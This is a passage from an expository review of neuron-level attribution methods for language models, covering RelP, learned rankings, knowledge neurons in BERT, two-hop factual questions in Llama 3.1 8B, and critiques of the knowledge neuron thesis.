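Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided the backward pass altogether. Their method uses the fact that each neuron adds a vector to the residual stream. One can apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at any layer, as if that layer were the last, and read off a probability for each token. A neuron's score is the change in the log probability of the answer $t$ when its vector is added to the stream:

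$$\text{Imp}_i = \log p\big(t \mid x_{\text{mid}} + a_i\,w_{\text{out},i}\big) - \log p\big(t \mid x_{\text{mid}}\big).$$

Here $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the residual stream just before the neuron's feed-forward block adds to it. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.02 without the neuron's vector and 0.03 with it, the score is $\log 1.5 = 0.41$. A neuron that raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.61 adds the same 0.01 but scores only 0.017. Without the logarithm, neurons in the middle layers, where the answer's probability is often still tiny, would look negligible beside those in the last few layers.

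Yu and Ananiadou compared this formula with seven other methods, and it did best on all three of their metrics. It doesn't use a small-change approximation, so it avoids the saturation problem that gradients have. Its main limitation is that it leaves out indirect effects, so a neuron in layer 5 that matters only because it activates another in layer 20 scores close to zero. Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons their formula finds "value neurons" and use a separate procedure to look for "query neurons", the earlier ones that activate them. A gradient covers both kinds in one calculation because it follows every path from the neuron to the output.

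### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, takes one backward pass like attribution patching but changes the slopes that this pass uses. Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time as Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), and adopted their name for it. The forward pass stays the same, so the model gives its usual output. In the backward pass, linear steps fitted to the current input replace the nonlinear ones:

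| Step in the model | Formula | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (RMSNorm) | $x_i \big/ \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | Treats the denominator as a constant |
| SiLU | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | Treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk}\,v_k$ | Treats the attention weights $A_{qk}$ as constants |
| Product in a gated block | $\text{SiLU}(z)\,u$ | Halves the gradient through each factor |

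In the attention formula, $v_k$ is the vector the head takes from position $k$, and $A_{qk}$ is the weight it gives to that position.

The SiLU rule replaces the slope of the curve with the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point. At $z = 2$ the slopes are similar, 1.09 for the curve and 0.88 for the line. At $z = -1.28$, where SiLU reaches its minimum, the curve's slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient assigns no credit upstream for the gate's value. The line's slope there is 0.22, so RelP still assigns credit.

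The halving rule prevents double counting. Suppose a gated neuron has $z = 2$ and a second factor $u = 3$. Its activation is

$$2 \times 0.881 \times 3 = 5.28.$$

With $\sigma(z)$ held constant, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $0.881 \times 3$, and multiplying it by $z$ gives 5.28. The gradient with respect to $u$ is $2 \times 0.881$, and multiplying it by $u$ also gives 5.28. These scores add up to 10.57, twice the activation, and the doubling would repeat at every gated block on the way back. Halving both gradients brings the total back to 5.28. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this rule, the scores satisfy the same completeness property as integrated gradients, without summing over many steps.

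A neuron's RelP score is its activation, or the difference between its activation and a contrasting one, times the gradient from this modified pass. RelP treats attention weights as constants, which avoids the tiny gradients of a saturated softmax. But the score then leaves out any effect the neuron has by changing which positions a later head attends to, so RelP can entirely miss a neuron that affects the answer this way.

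### Comparing rankings

A ranking of neurons is useful only if the neurons at the top really produce the behavior. The usual test takes the $k$ highest-ranked neurons as a circuit $C$ and applies mean ablation, either to everything outside the circuit or to the circuit itself. Let $m$ be a number computed from the output, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", averaged over the test prompts. Write $m(M)$ for its value in the full model $M$, $m(C)$ when only the circuit keeps its actual activations, $m(\overline{C})$ when everything except the circuit does, and $m(\varnothing)$ when every neuron is at its mean. Then

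$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behavior on its own, and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower value is better and because an unrelated property of integrated gradients has the same name.

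For example, suppose the logit difference in favor of "are" is 4 in the full model and 0 when every neuron is at its mean. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves a difference of 0.4, its completeness is 0.1. If removing it leaves 2.8, its completeness is 0.7, which means that other neurons can produce most of the difference without the circuit, and the ranking has found only one of two groups that can back each other up. Faithfulness is 0.9 in both cases, so it would not reveal the second group on its own.

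### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues used both measures on a benchmark of incomplete sentences that need a singular or plural verb. The examples come in pairs. In the simplest of the four tasks, one pair is "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". The other three tasks put more words between subject and verb or embed one clause in another, as in "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers". They used the difference between the logits of the two verb forms as the target function. For each task, they averaged the attribution scores over 300 training pairs, took the highest-scoring components as a circuit, and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

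The hundredfold advantage of neuron activations over feed-forward outputs appeared in circuits that the researchers selected with integrated gradients. The score distributions help explain this advantage. Neuron scores had more extreme values, so a few top neurons could account for more of the effect. The high-scoring neurons were also spread fairly evenly across the layers, while the high-scoring coordinates of feed-forward outputs were nearly all in the last two layers. The same hundredfold advantage appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model from Google.

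With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons still needed somewhat more components than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features to reach the same quality. RelP closed this gap, and its circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position, so 200 is less than 0.05 percent of the neurons at even one position. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every comparison, although it used one backward pass and integrated gradients used ten. One exception was autoencoder features of the residual stream, where RelP brought no improvement.

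Some of the neurons in these circuits have an understandable connection to the task. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the following preposition, the top neurons were mostly in the middle layers and often responded to whether a noun is singular or plural. One of them, in layer 17, activates on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word, the top neurons were mostly in the final layers and related more to the form of the upcoming verb. The highest-scoring neuron, in layer 30, activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A label based on its typical activations would be unlikely to identify it as a neuron for English verb agreement.

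Matched prompts are easy to write for agreement but often unavailable for ordinary text, so the researchers repeated the test without them. They computed scores from the original prompts only, with zero as the baseline. Neuron activations again gave much smaller circuits than the other parts of the model, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both results also held with zero ablation in place of mean ablation. The test still depended on a contrast, because its metric was the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms, so someone had to know the wrong answer in advance. All four tasks also use short template sentences with a one-token answer that has one obvious alternative.

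Arora and colleagues also used RelP to score the connections between neurons. To keep the number of pairs manageable, they started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 connections per example. For each pair, they measured how much of the later neuron's value came from the earlier one. They could count every route between the two, but then an influence that passes from neuron A through neuron B to neuron C counts once for the connection from A to C and again for the connections from A to B and from B to C. They could instead block the gradient through the feed-forward blocks in between, which leaves only the more direct effect. Blocking worked better, and circuits with about 100,000 connections then reached a faithfulness above 80 percent.

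### Tests on larger components

The evidence for RelP is weaker when the components are larger. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test for methods that find circuits, ranks whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, or the connections between them. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on its five tasks for Llama 3.1 8B. The score averages the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over circuits of every size, so lower is better:

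| Method | What it ranks | Arithmetic | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | Components | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | Components | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching | Connections | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients (input path) | Connections | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| RelP | Connections | 0.00 | 0.08 |

RelP and plain attribution patching have the same average on this benchmark, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best attribution method on it. RelP did better on arithmetic and the harder of two sets of science questions, while attribution patching did better on the easier set and a multiple-choice task.

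In the arithmetic column, replacing the single gradient with integrated gradients lowered the error for whole components from 0.28 to 0.18. For connections, the single gradient was already almost perfect. The choice between components and connections made a far larger difference than the choice of gradient method, but neither result necessarily holds for individual neurons.

### Learning the ranking

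All the methods so far compute scores from a formula and test the ranking afterwards. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead trained the scores to do well on such a test. Each component $i$ gets a score $s_i$, which starts at zero. A training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number $k$, the size of the circuit for this step.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1, $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$, choosing the constant $c$ so that the weights add up to $k$.
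3. Run the model with each component set to a mixture, $\alpha_i$ times its own value plus $(1 - \alpha_i)$ times its value on a contrasting prompt.
4. Measure how well the model still prefers the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to strengthen that preference.

Because $k$ changes at every step, one ranking has to work for both small and large circuits. A component's weight can only grow as $k$ increases, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

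The method is closely related to integrated gradients. At the start all scores are equal, so every component has the same weight $t = k/n$, where $n$ is the number of components, and choosing $k$ at random picks a random point between the contrasting run and the original one. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to integrated gradients minus their average over all components, with each point on the path weighted by $6t(1-t)$, which is largest in the middle. The two methods differ from the second step on, because low-scoring components are then closer to their contrasting values, and the next gradient measures what each component contributes in that altered model. This lets training correct for components that back each other up, which no fixed path does.

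On the same benchmark's public leaderboard, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that many of the learned circuits give the right answer a much larger margin than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against that answer, even though the full model uses those components to produce its output. Training also maximised the logit difference used in the score, which gives the method an advantage that has little to do with explaining the model.

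Arora, Acharya and colleagues recognise that the metric is flawed and propose another, compactness. It measures how often a circuit still favours the right answer when everything outside it takes its contrasting value, and it gives small circuits much more weight. On this measure the lead nearly disappeared. The learned ranking was ahead of integrated gradients for some types of component, which included individual neurons, and close behind for others. When small values of $k$ were drawn more often, the learned ranking came out ahead, but its leaderboard score fell.

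The learned ranking also gives each component a single score for the whole dataset, and it takes thousands of training steps on pairs of prompts. Finding which neurons produced "Dublin" on a single prompt would require training a separate ranking for that prompt, which the study did not test.

### From a ranking to a shortlist

If different methods put the same neurons at the top, the choice between them matters less. Yao and colleagues checked this for agreement in Pythia-1B, using sentences like "The key to the cabinet". They scored neurons with RelP and then varied the method in three ways:

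| Change to the method | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use integrated gradients with 8 steps | 44 | Not reported |
| Use a contrasting baseline instead of zero | 50 | 944 |
| Let gradients flow through the other feed-forward blocks | 42 | 356 |

The methods largely agree on the top 50 neurons. Further down the ranking, the third change replaces about two thirds of the neurons. A claim about the ten most important neurons is therefore much safer than a claim about the thousandth, at least for a behavior that depends on so few neurons. The methods may agree less on behaviors that depend on many neurons with small effects.

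The number of neurons a behavior needs can change as a model trains. Yao and colleagues counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject it took to control at least half of the agreement behavior. In Pythia-1B, the count fell from 555 early in training, when the model already got 99 percent of the test pairs right, to 31 at the end, when it got 95 percent right.

They describe RelP as a "hypothesis generator" and used interventions to decide which neurons to keep. Let $G$ be the model's average preference for the correct verb in log probability, which was 3.48 on the original sentences and $-3.48$ on the sentences with the opposite subject. They measured a circuit's necessity by setting it to its mean activations, and its sufficiency by giving it the activations from the opposite sentence:

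$$\text{Nec} = \frac{G - G_{\text{mean}}}{G}, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{opposite}}}.$$

They started with 21 candidate neurons and removed three, one at a time, each time choosing the neuron whose removal had the least effect. The final circuit had the remaining 18 neurons and one attention head. Setting the circuit's activations to their means lowered the preference from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78 percent. Replacing them with activations from the opposite sentence moved the preference to $-2.29$, a sufficiency of 83 percent. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia, necessity was 73 percent and sufficiency was 82 percent.

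The final circuit included neurons that push against the correct verb. Yao and colleagues kept the strong ones because they wanted to describe the model's mechanism, not just the part that produces the right answer. Training for maximum faithfulness would tend to remove them. Ten of the 18 neurons act at the subject, several words before the verb, and influence the verb only through the attention head. A score that counts only a neuron's direct contribution to the answer, like Yu and Ananiadou's, would be a poor way to find these ten.

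The researchers added a few candidates by hand to those from RelP. These came from a separate analysis of which neurons write along the direction the next layer uses to represent number. This second source is a sensible precaution, because ablation cannot find neurons that the gradient left off the shortlist.

Interventions also need controls. Replacing the first feed-forward block's entire output at the subject with its mean seriously damaged the model's predictions, while doing the same to the sixth block had almost no effect. Yao and colleagues took this as a sign that the first block builds the representation of number, and left it out of the circuit. The 78 percent therefore covers how the model carries number from the subject to the verb, but not how it recognises number. The circuit worked on most variations of the sentence, but failed when they added an adverb before the verb, as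 in "The guard near the doctors often".

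## Finding the neurons behind one factual answer

A gradient score applies to one output on one input. A researcher can look for the neurons that led a model to "Dublin" on one prompt, then repeat the calculation for "Paris" on another. This specificity is the main strength of gradient attribution, since a list of neurons that matter to the model in general would do little to explain or change a single answer. If the scores are specific, different facts should have different top-scoring neurons, and changing those neurons should affect the chosen answer much more than other answers. Two studies provide evidence on this, one with BERT and one with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of Llama trained to answer users' questions.

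### From paraphrases to knowledge neurons

The highest-scoring neurons for a single prompt may have little to do with the fact. Some might raise the probability of "Dublin" only because the grammar of the sentence calls for a name. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Damai Dai and colleagues dealt with this by scoring the same fact in several phrasings. They assumed that the neurons expressing the fact would score high in most phrasings, while neurons that respond to particular words or grammar would not. Their procedure for one fact has four steps:

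1. Write several different prompts that all ask for the same object, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank.
2. For each prompt, compute integrated gradients for the neurons at the masked position, with the probability of the correct answer as the target function, a baseline of zero and 20 steps.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons whose scores are above 0.2 times the highest score.
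4. Keep only the neurons that passed step 3 in more than a fraction $p$ of the prompts.

The researchers started with $p = 0.7$ for each relation, then raised or lowered it by 0.05 at a time until the relation's facts had between two and five neurons on average. They called the remaining neurons knowledge neurons. If a fact has nine prompts and the highest score on one of them is 0.10, a neuron needs a score above 0.02 to pass on that prompt. With $p = 0.7$, it has to pass on at least seven of the nine.

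The researchers tuned $p$ so that the procedure would find two to five neurons per fact. It found 4.13 on average, but because of this tuning, the average isn't evidence that BERT uses about four neurons for a fact.

The prompts came from ParaRel, a collection of templates that experts wrote for 38 relations. For the relation between a product and its manufacturer, two of the templates are "[X] is produced by [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]". Dai and colleagues dropped the relations with fewer than four templates, which left 34 relations with an average of 8.63 templates each. Filling in the subjects gave 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts.

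### Why high activation is not enough

For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with each neuron's activation as its score. They tuned the thresholds in the same way, so both methods selected about four neurons per fact. They then set the selected neurons to zero, or doubled their activations, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer:

| | Integrated gradients | Activation |
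|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in probability after zeroing | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in probability after doubling | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The percentages are relative, so a fall of 29 percent would take a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43.

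Almost half of the neurons selected by activation for one fact were also selected for a fact with a different relation. These neurons had little effect on the answer. For the relation between a product and its developer, zeroing them even made the correct answer more likely.

The formula for the gradient score explains the difference. An activation measures how strongly the input excites a neuron, but not how the neuron's output affects the answer. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 3.0 and an average gradient of 0.001 along the path, while neuron B has an activation of 0.5 and an average gradient of 0.2. Multiplying the two gives integrated gradients of 0.003 for A and 0.1 for B, so the gradient method ranks B first even though A has the higher activation. Neuron A might be active on nearly all text and add a vector that hardly affects the choice between "Dublin" and other words.

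The paraphrase filter removes neurons that respond to only one phrasing, but it keeps neurons that are active on all text, because they are also active on every paraphrase. The filter therefore works well only if the scores already measure influence on the answer.

However, raw activation is a weak baseline. The study did not try subtracting each neuron's average activation over many texts, which would have removed most of the neurons that are always active. It also did not compare integrated gradients with the product of gradient and activation, which takes less compute. The results show that information about the output helps a great deal, but not that the 20 integration steps were necessary.

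The zeroing test is also similar to the criterion used to select the neurons. The scores use a baseline of zero, so a large fall after zeroing partly confirms that the scores were good estimates. Doubling is a more independent test because the integral covers only activations between zero and the actual value. The 31 percent increase is therefore some further evidence, although doubling still acts on the same neurons and the same answer.

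Zeroing the selected neurons left, on average, about 71 percent of the correct answer's probability. They influence the answer, but the model does not depend on them alone. Dai and colleagues noted that when a relation's neurons are spread more widely, controlling an answer more fully may require changing more neurons.

### What activates the selected neurons

A neuron might score high on ParaRel's short templates without responding to the same fact in ordinary writing. To test this, the researchers used Bing to collect up to ten texts per fact that contained both the subject and the object, and up to ten that contained the subject, with no requirement on the object. They masked the object in the first set (210,217 texts) and random words in the second (266,020 texts). A third set consisted of randomly sampled prompts.

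The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on the first set, 0.019 on the second and −0.018 on the third. The neurons selected by activation averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 on all three sets. The knowledge neurons responded much more selectively, but their average activation on the relevant texts was only a fifth as high, so a search for the most active neurons would tend to miss them.

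For the fact about Ireland, the procedure selected one neuron in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Their average activation was 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on "Dublin just might be the most iconic destination in all of Ireland". The masked word was "Dublin" in both sentences, so the neurons do not simply respond whenever "Dublin" is the answer. They seem to need a sentence about the capital. (Some of the averages in the study are as low as −0.59, while BERT's activation function, GELU, never gives a value below about −0.17. The researchers probably recorded the values before applying it, which does not affect the comparison.)

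These examples don't show whether the two neurons respond to Ireland's capital or to capitals in general. A sentence about Oslo as the capital and largest city of Norway would help distinguish the two, but the control texts were not matched in this way. The second set contained the right subject with random words masked, and most of those words would not have been names of capitals.

### The fact or the relation

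Paraphrases cannot separate a fact from its relation either. Every prompt for the fact about Ireland asks for a capital, so a neuron that promotes the names of capitals will pass the filter as easily as one specific to Dublin. The overlap figures suggest that this happens, since two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, or 30 percent of the average fact's neurons.

In *Finding patterns in Knowledge Attribution for Transformers*, Juneja and Agarwal (2022) examined the overlap more closely in a 12-layer multilingual BERT. They used the correct answer's logit as the target function and kept neurons whose scores passed a threshold in more than half of the prompts. They then varied the threshold and compared the neurons for France and Paris with those for Germany and Berlin.

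As the threshold became stricter, the overlap rose over part of the range, roughly between 0.1 and 0.25 times the highest score. If the shared neurons were only noise, a stricter threshold should have steadily removed them. The overlap showed no such rise when Juneja and Agarwal compared the fact about Paris with the unrelated fact that cows eat grass. The shared neurons for the two capitals were mostly in layers 7 to 10, with fewer in the last layers. Juneja and Agarwal concluded that the middle layers represent the relation and the last layers find the particular answer. This pattern is plausible but not established, because the comparison covered only two capitals and one unrelated fact.

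They also translated the prompts about Paris into French. The English and French prompts shared nearly as many neurons as two sets of English prompts did. This overlap persisted at higher thresholds than the overlap between Paris and Berlin, but disappeared at about 0.5. At least in this example, the selected neurons therefore depend more on the fact than on the language of the question. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) later adapted the method to large language models, still using fill-in-the-blank questions. It combined scores across queries and languages to find neurons associated with the same fact in every language.

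When Juneja and Agarwal applied the method to subject-verb agreement, the highest scores were less than half those for the facts about capitals. They took this as a sign that the model spreads grammatical knowledge over more neurons. A procedure that keeps two to five neurons would describe such behavior poorly.

### Changing an answer through its neurons

If the selected neurons are specific to a fact, changing their weights should change that fact and little else. Dai and colleagues tried this with ten facts from each relation that BERT had learned. For each fact, they chose a different object of the same type, such as another city, and tried to make it the model's answer. They first discarded any knowledge neuron that appeared in 10 percent or more of the facts with the same relation. This extra filter is an admission that the original procedure lets relation neurons through. They then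 changed the output vector of each remaining neuron:

$$w_{\text{out},i} \;\leftarrow\; w_{\text{out},i} - e_{\text{old}} + 8\,e_{\text{new}},$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the word embeddings of the old and new answers. If the neuron has an activation of 5, the edit adds $-5\,e_{\text{old}} + 40\,e_{\text{new}}$ to what it writes to the residual stream. BERT uses the same embeddings to compute its logits, so this tends to make the new answer more likely.

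The results for knowledge neurons and for the same number of random neurons were as follows:

| | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer no longer the top prediction | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| New answer is the top prediction | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Increase in perplexity, same relation | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Increase in perplexity, other relations | 7.2 | 4.3 |

Perplexity rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answers. A perplexity of 28, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of 1/28, or about 0.036.

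Changing about four neurons installed a new answer in a third of cases, a considerable effect for such a small edit. But random neurons are a weak baseline, because the edit only has an effect when a neuron is active, and many random neurons are nearly inactive at the blank. A stricter baseline would have used neurons that were equally active but had low attribution scores.

Knowledge neurons for different relations hardly overlap, yet editing them raised perplexity on other relations by 7.2, more than editing random neurons did. Two facts with entirely different shortlists may still depend on some of the same neurons, because a neuron on one fact's shortlist may have narrowly missed the other's. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* describes the damage to other knowledge as small, which is reasonable if perplexity on the other relations was near the 120 to 144 that the researchers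 measured in their next experiment.

In that experiment they tried to erase whole relations. For each of four relations that often involve personal information, they took the 20 knowledge neurons that appeared in the most facts and set their output vectors to zero:

| Erased relation | Its perplexity before | After | Other relations before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 120.3 | 121.6 |
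| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 143.6 | 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 120.1 | 125.3 |
| Place of work | 58.0 | 140.0 | 138.0 | 151.9 |

In every case, erasing a relation hurt BERT's predictions for that relation far more than for the others, so the neurons were specific to their relation. But "erasing" overstates the result. For citizenship, the typical probability of the correct answer fell from about 0.036 to 0.026, so nearly three quarters of it remained. For places of birth, it fell by half, but it started below 0.001, so BERT mostly did not know the answers to begin with. Whether a successful edit also shows that the edited neurons store the fact is a separate and disputed question.

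### A question that takes two steps

BERT could answer its queries by looking up an object directly from a subject and a relation. The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is harder because the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin without writing down the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied such questions in 2025 using transcoders, auxiliary networks trained to replace neurons with more readable components. Arora and colleagues repeated the study in 2026 with the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

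They wrote 50 questions of this form and began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the next token would be the answer. They scored neurons with RelP, the one-pass method that replaces nonlinear steps with linear ones, and used zero as the baseline. Unlike the BERT study, they scored neurons at every token position, so they could also find neurons that matter where the model reads "Dallas". They kept each neuron whose score was at least 0.5 percent of the target function. For the question about Dallas, this left 257 neurons.

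The target function was the sum of the five highest logits, not the logit of "Austin". This avoids having to choose a wrong answer for comparison, but makes the scores less specific, because a neuron that raises all five logits equally still gets credit.

This may be one reason why the researchers had to remove 12 neurons by hand. These neurons, each in a different layer, appeared in the results for every dataset and at many token positions. They were always active and seemed to carry no information about the task. Gradient attribution filters out such common neurons much better than activation does, but it left these 12 in the results.

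The researchers then searched the 257 neurons for ones with meaningful descriptions. A language model had written these descriptions for an earlier project, which generated 20 candidates for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. The researchers picked 23 neurons and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Active in the negative direction |
|---|---|---|---|
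| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | 4 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | 4 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | 1 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | 1 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | 3 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | 0 |

The Dallas neurons are early in the model and the Austin neurons are at the end, which fits the order of the proposed steps. Thirteen of the 23 neurons contribute through negative activations.

The neurons match their group names only loosely. According to the descriptions, one of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the Austin neurons responds to words ending in "un". Each of these neurons also takes part in other answers, so if anything is specific to the question about Dallas, it is the combination of neurons.

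Arora and colleagues tested the groups by steering them, which means multiplying the activations of all neurons in a group by a constant. A constant of 0 turns the group off, 2 doubles it, and a negative number reverses its sign. They chose one constant between −4 and 4 for each group. Steering changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups, all except "State". The changes matched the groups' names. For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin.

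This is good evidence that the five groups influence the model's answer to this question, but weaker evidence that they are how the model normally finds it. A constant of 4 or −4 can push neurons far outside their usual range, and the researchers did not compare the groups with randomly chosen ones of the same size. They also did not check whether the 23 neurons could produce the answer without the other 234, although they had used faithfulness and completeness to test this for verb agreement. "State" may have had no effect because other neurons provide the same information, or because the model needs only the state's name and not the concept of a state.

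The match with the earlier study is encouraging because that study used a different model and different components. But the researchers knew the earlier categories and had 257 neurons to choose from, which made them more likely to find some that fit.

### One neuron on fifty questions, and ten thousand sums

Arora and colleagues next steered the highest-scoring neuron in the "Say a capital" group on all 50 questions. The neuron is in layer 23, and its description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. They multiplied its activation by constants from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. On most questions, steering this neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

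The effect recurs on most of the questions, so selecting among many constants for a single prompt cannot explain it. But the effect is on a step that all the questions share, getting from a state to its capital. The neuron is specific to that relation, like some that Dai and colleagues found in BERT, so identifying it does not explain why the answer is Austin rather than Sacramento.

Addition is a better test of how closely attribution follows the query, because researchers can vary the answer systematically. Arora and colleagues gave the same model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. They measured this dependence with the AUROC, the probability that a neuron scores higher on a random sum whose answer ends in a given digit than on a random sum whose answer doesn't. A value of 0.5 means no relationship,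 and values near 0 or 1 mean the score nearly determines whether the answer ends in that digit.

For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron had an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. One neuron in layer 21 reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1. Its score averaged 2.40 percent of the target on those sums and 0.04 percent on the others.

With hundreds of thousands of neurons to search, some might have produced such values by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search for the remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no common factor with 10, the values stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. If chance explained the earlier values, the search should have found similar ones for these numbers too. This makes the dependence on the last digit convincing, but the values measure how scores vary between queries, not the effect of removing the neurons.

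No one would have found these neurons from their descriptions. For example, the description of one neuron that contributes to answers ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American history. A researcher who picked neurons by description, as in the Dallas case, could easily have missed it.

### Replacing the hand selection

In the Dallas study, someone had to choose the 23 neurons by reading descriptions and deciding which were relevant. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) automated this step for the same questions about capitals. It uses each neuron's role in those questions rather than a general description of the neuron. It computes how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each of the most likely next tokens. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects.

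Measuring the effect of each input token matters because a neuron's activation often depends on words far back in the text. The researchers checked this by sampling 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The eight preceding tokens could largely account for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. A label based on the words right around an activation will often miss its cause.

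Standard clustering methods grouped the neurons poorly. With 16 groups, k-means, a common method, put neurons with opposite effects on every candidate answer together in 14.4 percent of pairs, compared with 0.1 percent for the new method. Mixed groups are a problem for steering because a change to the whole group partly cancels itself out.

A language model then describes each group, and a second step tests the description by using it to predict the group's scores. On eight groups from the questions about capitals, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "Say Austin", the average correlation between predicted and actual contributions to the output was 0.81 for the automatic descriptions and 0.65 for human ones. For the effects of input tokens, the two were nearly equal, at about 0.77 for the automatic descriptions and 0.78 for the human ones.

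This removes much of the freedom to choose neurons that fit an expected explanation, but the researchers still set the number of groups by hand. The groups are also not sharply separate. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each item is much closer to its own group than to any other, was only 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The boundary between "Texas" and "State" therefore depends partly on the number of groups the researchers choose.

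## Does a high score show where a fact is stored?

The name "knowledge neurons" implies that BERT keeps a fact in the neurons that Dai and colleagues selected, which is a stronger claim than that the neurons influence the answer. The argument for it has three premises:

1. For a given fact, a few neurons score much higher than the rest.
2. The same few neurons score high in different phrasings of the query.
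3. Changing these neurons changes the answer.

The conclusion is that the model stores the fact in those neurons. If it stores the link between Ireland and Dublin there, removing the neurons should stop it from connecting the two however the prompt is worded, but it should still be able to name the capital of France. The three premises hold only for some facts, and the conclusion could be false even when they all hold.

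### A few neurons score high

The lists for facts are short partly because of the threshold Dai and colleagues tuned, and the same procedure also gives short lists for things that are not facts. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to the grammatical number of determiners ("this" and "that" are singular, "these" and "those" plural). Their sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They inserted each of 283 determiner-noun combinations into 1,000 sentences and looked for neurons that scored high in most of them, as Dai and colleagues had done with paraphrases.

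In BERT, one neuron in layer 9 passed the filter for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another, in layer 10, passed for most combinations with "this" or "that" and for none with the plural determiners. The main text gives its rates as 93 percent for "this" and 75 percent for "that", but the appendix gives 88 and 81. The researchers made the result neater by leaving out a third neuron, which passed for about 90 percent of the singular combinations but also for 3 percent of those with "these". When the model had to choose the form of the noun instead of the determiner, they listed more than 20 neurons for the singular and more than 20 for the plural.

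Niu and colleagues also compared how concentrated the scores were for grammar and for facts. One of their measures takes the attribution scores for $n$ prompts, scales each prompt's scores to a vector of length 1, and puts these vectors together in a matrix. If $\sigma_1$ is the matrix's largest singular value, the measure is

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}.$$

It equals 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are all at right angles to each other. With two prompts, it is the absolute value of the cosine between their vectors. The values for determiners fell in the same range as those for facts, and the selected neurons were in the same upper layers.

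A model also learns rules of grammar, and it might store such a rule in a few neurons. Niu and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may handle both facts and grammar. If so, a short list of neurons indicates only that the output depends on some regularity that recurs across the prompts, which need not be a fact about the world.

### The same neurons recur across phrasings

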